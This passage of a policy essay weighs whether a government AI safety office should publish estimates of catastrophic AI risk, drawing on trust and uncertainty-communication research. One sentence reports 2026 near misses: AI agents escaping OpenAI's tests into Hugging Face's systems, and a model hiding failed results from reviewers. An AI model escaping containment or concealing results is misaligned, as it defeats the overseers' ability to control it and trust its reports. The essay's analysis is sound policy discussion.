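The World Health Organization declared a pandemic of another swine flu in June 2009. Its definition of a pandemic depended on how widely a virus had spread, but many people took the word to mean that the virus was especially deadly. In July the British government published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths without giving its probability. About 460 people in Britain had died by the following spring. A review that Fineberg chaired found no sign that drug companies had influenced the declaration, but criticised the organisation for having no good measure of severity. The organisation was right about the spread but left people to guess how dangerous the virus was. An official who says only that AI poses "catastrophic risks" also leaves people to guess at the danger.

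### A danger that comes only once

A tornado forecaster gets hundreds of results a year and can use them to adjust her threshold for issuing a warning. Someone who warns of extinction can't do this, and if nothing happens, people may think the warning was foolish. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, posted on an online forum in 2022, describes a boy who honestly warns of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf and call him an alarmist, though even if his estimates were perfectly accurate, no wolf would appear 19 times in 20.

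Near misses are the only feedback available before a catastrophe. In 2026 they have included AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and into Hugging Face's systems, and a model that hid failed results from reviewers. They are ambiguous evidence, since one person may focus on how much worse an escape could have been and another on the fact that people noticed and stopped it. In 2011 Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and a colleague found that people unharmed by a hurricane near miss could become less willing to protect themselves from the next one. An office should therefore say in advance which incidents would raise its estimate of the risk, or it will be tempted to interpret each one to suit its existing view.

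AI has also had small false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This episode is a fair reason to ask companies for better evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether much more capable systems are safe.

A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a warning leads governments to halve it. The chance of survival rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent, so survival is almost no evidence about whether the warning was worth giving. Companies and governments spent heavily fixing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was never serious.

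If a warning instead drove rival states to race, it could make the catastrophe more likely. The cost-loss rule would then count against giving the warning, however probable the catastrophe was. So how an official expects governments to respond matters as much as the probability estimate.

Different responses also become worthwhile at different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three measures would avert a loss of 1,000. Making companies report dangerous incidents costs 1, so it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. Independent tests before release cost 20, so they need a probability above 2 per cent. Halting the largest training runs costs 200, so it needs a probability above 20 per cent. If the probability is 5 per cent, a government should adopt the first two measures and not the third. An official who publishes only the 5 per cent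 estimate has left out the costs needed to choose among them.

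## Whether taking a position costs an office public trust

The main practical argument for positional neutrality is that an office could lose public trust by publishing its estimate of the risk, even if the estimate is sound and the office has a good reason to publish it. AISI can reassure people about a harmless model, or get them to take precautions against a dangerous one, only if they believe its staff. If half the country decides that the institute has taken sides, that half will not believe its next warning.

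Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly on vaccines, climate change and economic statistics rather than AI. People seem to keep trusting a speaker who gives a number and admits uncertainty, and are fairly tolerant of one who recommends a policy. They lose trust in a speaker who backs the other party's candidate.

### Giving a number and admitting doubt

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments involving 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as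 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They all rated their trust out of seven.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could be chance, but the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations and vague wording lowered it by 0.21. In two of the experiments, the source was the civil servants responsible for the figures, and no way of expressing uncertainty significantly reduced trust in these officials compared with giving the figure alone.

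The BBC experiment used a live article in October 2019 that showed readers the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got similar results for Covid statistics with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Vague wording again lowered trust in the numbers and their source, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.

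Statisticians can measure unemployment fairly well, while a range for AI catastrophe might run from 0.1 to 20 per cent. But one of the online experiments used a very wide range, telling people that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, "range between 17,000 and 215,000", and trust in the number held up. Trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation when people saw the same range without the central figure. AISI might therefore do better with "about 3 per cent, but possibly anywhere from 0.1 to 20" than with the range alone. It should give the 3 per cent estimate only if its scientists believe it, since inventing a middle figure to seem trustworthy would be dishonest.

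The harder problem is that these experiments used facts that can in principle be checked, while the odds of a catastrophe are a judgement about the future. Nobody knows whether people would accept a range as readily if it described their own chance of dying.

An office that admits low confidence should also expect people to rely on its estimate less. In a randomised trial reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people told that the evidence for wearing eye protection against Covid was low quality trusted the information less than people told it was high quality, and were less inclined to wear eye protection. This is a drawback if the office wants people to act, but people ought to trust a weak estimate less than a strong one, and a confidence label is meant to help them do so.

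Admitting uncertainty doesn't appear to damage trust in the speaker. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies found none individually. Only seven were free of major methodological problems, though, and most used invented speakers. People may react differently to a real institute whose minister they already dislike.

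The average may also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, report that people respond better to admitted uncertainty when the evidence goes against what they already believe. People who think the danger from AI is hype, whose trust an office most fears losing, might then respond well to a hedged warning, while people who already expect disaster might respond badly.

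### Saying that experts disagree

Saying only that experts disagree has a worse record than giving a range, even if an official does it to protect the office's credibility. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 48 publications covering 68 experiments and nearly 39,000 people. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Reports of disagreement or conflicting evidence had negative effects in 17 of the publications and a positive main effect in none.

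That overstates the danger for AI. In more than half of those 17, part of the harm was that people came to think scientists were less certain. That conclusion is wrong about vaccines and autism, the subject of some false balance experiments among the 17, but accurate about AI catastrophe.

A later analysis also suggests a smaller gap between the effects of reporting disagreement and reporting ranges. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reporting disagreement had an effect of only −0.12 standard deviations. Disagreement and ranges both slightly worsened people's attitudes but did not make the speaker less credible. So an office that reports the real spread of expert opinion probably loses little trust by doing so, and it has no good reason to think that saying "experts disagree"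 is the safe choice.

### Informing people and persuading them

Officials also have to decide whether to argue for a conclusion or set out the evidence. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared the two styles in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. Their persuasive texts were National Health Service advice to get a Covid vaccine and government arguments for a new nuclear power station. They rewrote each text to give drawbacks as well as benefits, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct common misunderstandings.

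The 1,959 British adults who read the vaccine texts trusted the two styles about equally. The 1,034 who read the nuclear texts trusted the rewritten version and its producers slightly more, by 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations. In both cases, any extra trust in the rewritten version came mainly from people who started out neutral or hostile to vaccines or nuclear power.

The persuasive nuclear text won more support for the power station, even though readers trusted it less. A government that wants a particular AI law may therefore win more support by campaigning than by publishing a careful assessment, though doubters may trust the government less. This is a reason for a prime minister to argue for guardrails while AISI sets out the evidence. But the texts didn't name their source, and most British readers would know that the prime minister is AISI's boss.

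The rewritten texts were not neutral if neutrality means taking no position. The vaccine text stated that the vaccines don't alter DNA and gave their measured effectiveness. It left the decision about vaccination to the reader, much as an institutional judgement does.

### Recommending a policy

A scientist can sometimes recommend a policy without losing credibility. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The versions ranged from a report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that Wilson and his colleagues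 kept their credibility after five of the six.

The exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations. A call to limit emissions from coal plants did Wilson no harm, so people seem to have objected to the particular policy rather than to a scientist taking a position. For AI, a call for companies to report dangerous incidents would probably annoy few people, while a call to halt the largest training runs might annoy many.

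This is weak evidence for a government office to rely on. People read a single post by a man they had never heard of, who didn't work for the government. An office that recommended policies every month for years might build a reputation, which one post can't do.

Surveys suggest that most people don't object in principle to scientists advocating for policies. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking. Support was stronger, at 83 per cent, for scientists talking to the public about science. Right-leaning people and conservatives were less supportive of scientists' involvement.

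These answers are about scientists in general, and people may change their minds when scientists' advice starts to affect them. *An anchor in troubled times* reports German surveys in which agreement that political decisions should rest on science rose from 56 per cent in September 2019 to 81 per cent in April 2020, during the pandemic. Agreement that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose significantly. The questions about science in politics had switched from climate change to Covid, which may explain part of the change. Still, many Germans apparently wanted politicians to follow the evidence and scientists to stay out of politics.

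### Backing a candidate

The clearest evidence that taking sides reduces trust comes from a study of a scientific journal's election endorsement. In October 2020 *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

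Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. These effects are very large for this kind of research, about 20 times what van der Bles and colleagues found for stating a range. The endorsement also changed behaviour. When Zhang offered everyone articles about vaccines and new Covid variants, 23 per cent of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 37 per cent of those who hadn't. Trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

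The endorsement only slightly increased Biden supporters' trust in the journal, and it didn't noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Trump supporters who hadn't expected an endorsement lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. Zhang takes this as a sign that they were reacting to new information about the journal, not just to a mention of politics. But the study had no follow-up, so the damage may have faded. *Nature* is also a private journal, not a government office. And the experiment can't separate the effect of the journal's criticism of Trump from the effect of its request that people vote for Biden.

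Here is how the evidence bears on sentences that AISI might publish. The figures in the first example are invented.

| What the office does | Example | Likely cost in trust | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a factual judgement | "We put the chance at about 3 per cent, but it could be 0.1 or 20." | Little or none | Good for statistics, untested for catastrophes |
| Recommends a policy | "Parliament should ban the largest training runs." | Depends on the policy | Modest, with one experiment on one post |
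| Backs a party | "Vote for the party that will regulate AI." | Large among other parties' voters | Good for a journal, untested for government offices |

### When the risk itself becomes partisan

The table is based on the assumption that listeners can tell a factual judgement from a partisan one, and politicians can make that difficult. When Trump called talk of AI risk a hoax, an American government scientist who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would have been contradicting the president. Many of his supporters would have heard an attack on him, however carefully she worded the estimate. In that case the loss of trust might be closer to the one *Nature* suffered.

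American voters had not divided this way by 2025. In Pew Research Center surveys that year, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. But just over half of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with little more than a third of Democrats. The questions weren't about extinction and predated the arguments of autumn 2026. Democrats' distrust probably had a lot to do with who was president, so a government AI office may gain and lose trust at elections whatever it publishes.

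In Britain, the two main parties haven't taken opposite sides on catastrophic risk. A Conservative prime minister founded AISI, and a Labour one read its warning out to MPs. This is evidence about politicians, not voters, but voters often take their cues from politicians. An estimate published before the parties take opposite sides would be less likely to sound like an attack on one of them.

Distance from ministers may also help an office keep public trust, though it doesn't remove partisan differences. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) analysed five Finnish surveys from April 2020 to March 2022, with 5,448 responses. Trust in science and the main scientific institutions stayed high throughout, while trust in the health ministry fell early in the pandemic. Supporters of the right-wing Finns Party trusted both the national health institute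 and the ministry less than other voters did.

### Silence before an incident

A silent office avoids this loss of trust until something goes wrong. The closest experiments are about overconfident officials. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read an announcement in which a government representative sounded either certain or uncertain about how well Covid vaccines worked. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell by 0.34 standard deviations more.

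In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues ran a similar test with 800 people. A fictional health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and later evidence overturned the claim. The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

Both experiments are evidence against the kind of confident reassurance that British ministers gave about BSE. They are weaker evidence against silence, because a silent official has made no claim that can turn out to be false. The public might forgive an office that never offered an opinion, but that seems less likely if people learn that the office had an opinion and shared it only with ministers.

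*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some support for that worry. Almost 35 per cent of the 763 vaccine-hesitant people in the study said official communication had made them more sceptical, and many complained of missing information. But they were already hesitant, and people often explain their own attitudes badly. When they chose the most trustworthy of four messages, 29 per cent picked one that mentioned only the vaccine's benefit, and 28 per cent picked one that gave benefits and harms in full. People don't necessarily notice what an official leaves out. The office loses trust when they find out, and by then the minister who preferred silence may have left.

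Suppose that publishing an estimate lowers trust in AISI by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that staying silent lowers it by 20 points if a serious AI accident follows. Silence then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 at 62 per cent. At that probability, publishing would preserve more trust on average even if the drop after an accident were only 4 points.

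The figures 2, 20 and 4 are invented. A warning about extinction wouldn't earn an office much credit after a cyberattack it hadn't mentioned, so an office that wants people to believe it after a disaster has to publish estimates for smaller disasters too. If a serious loss of control happened next year, AISI could point to its November 2026 letter but not to any probability estimate.
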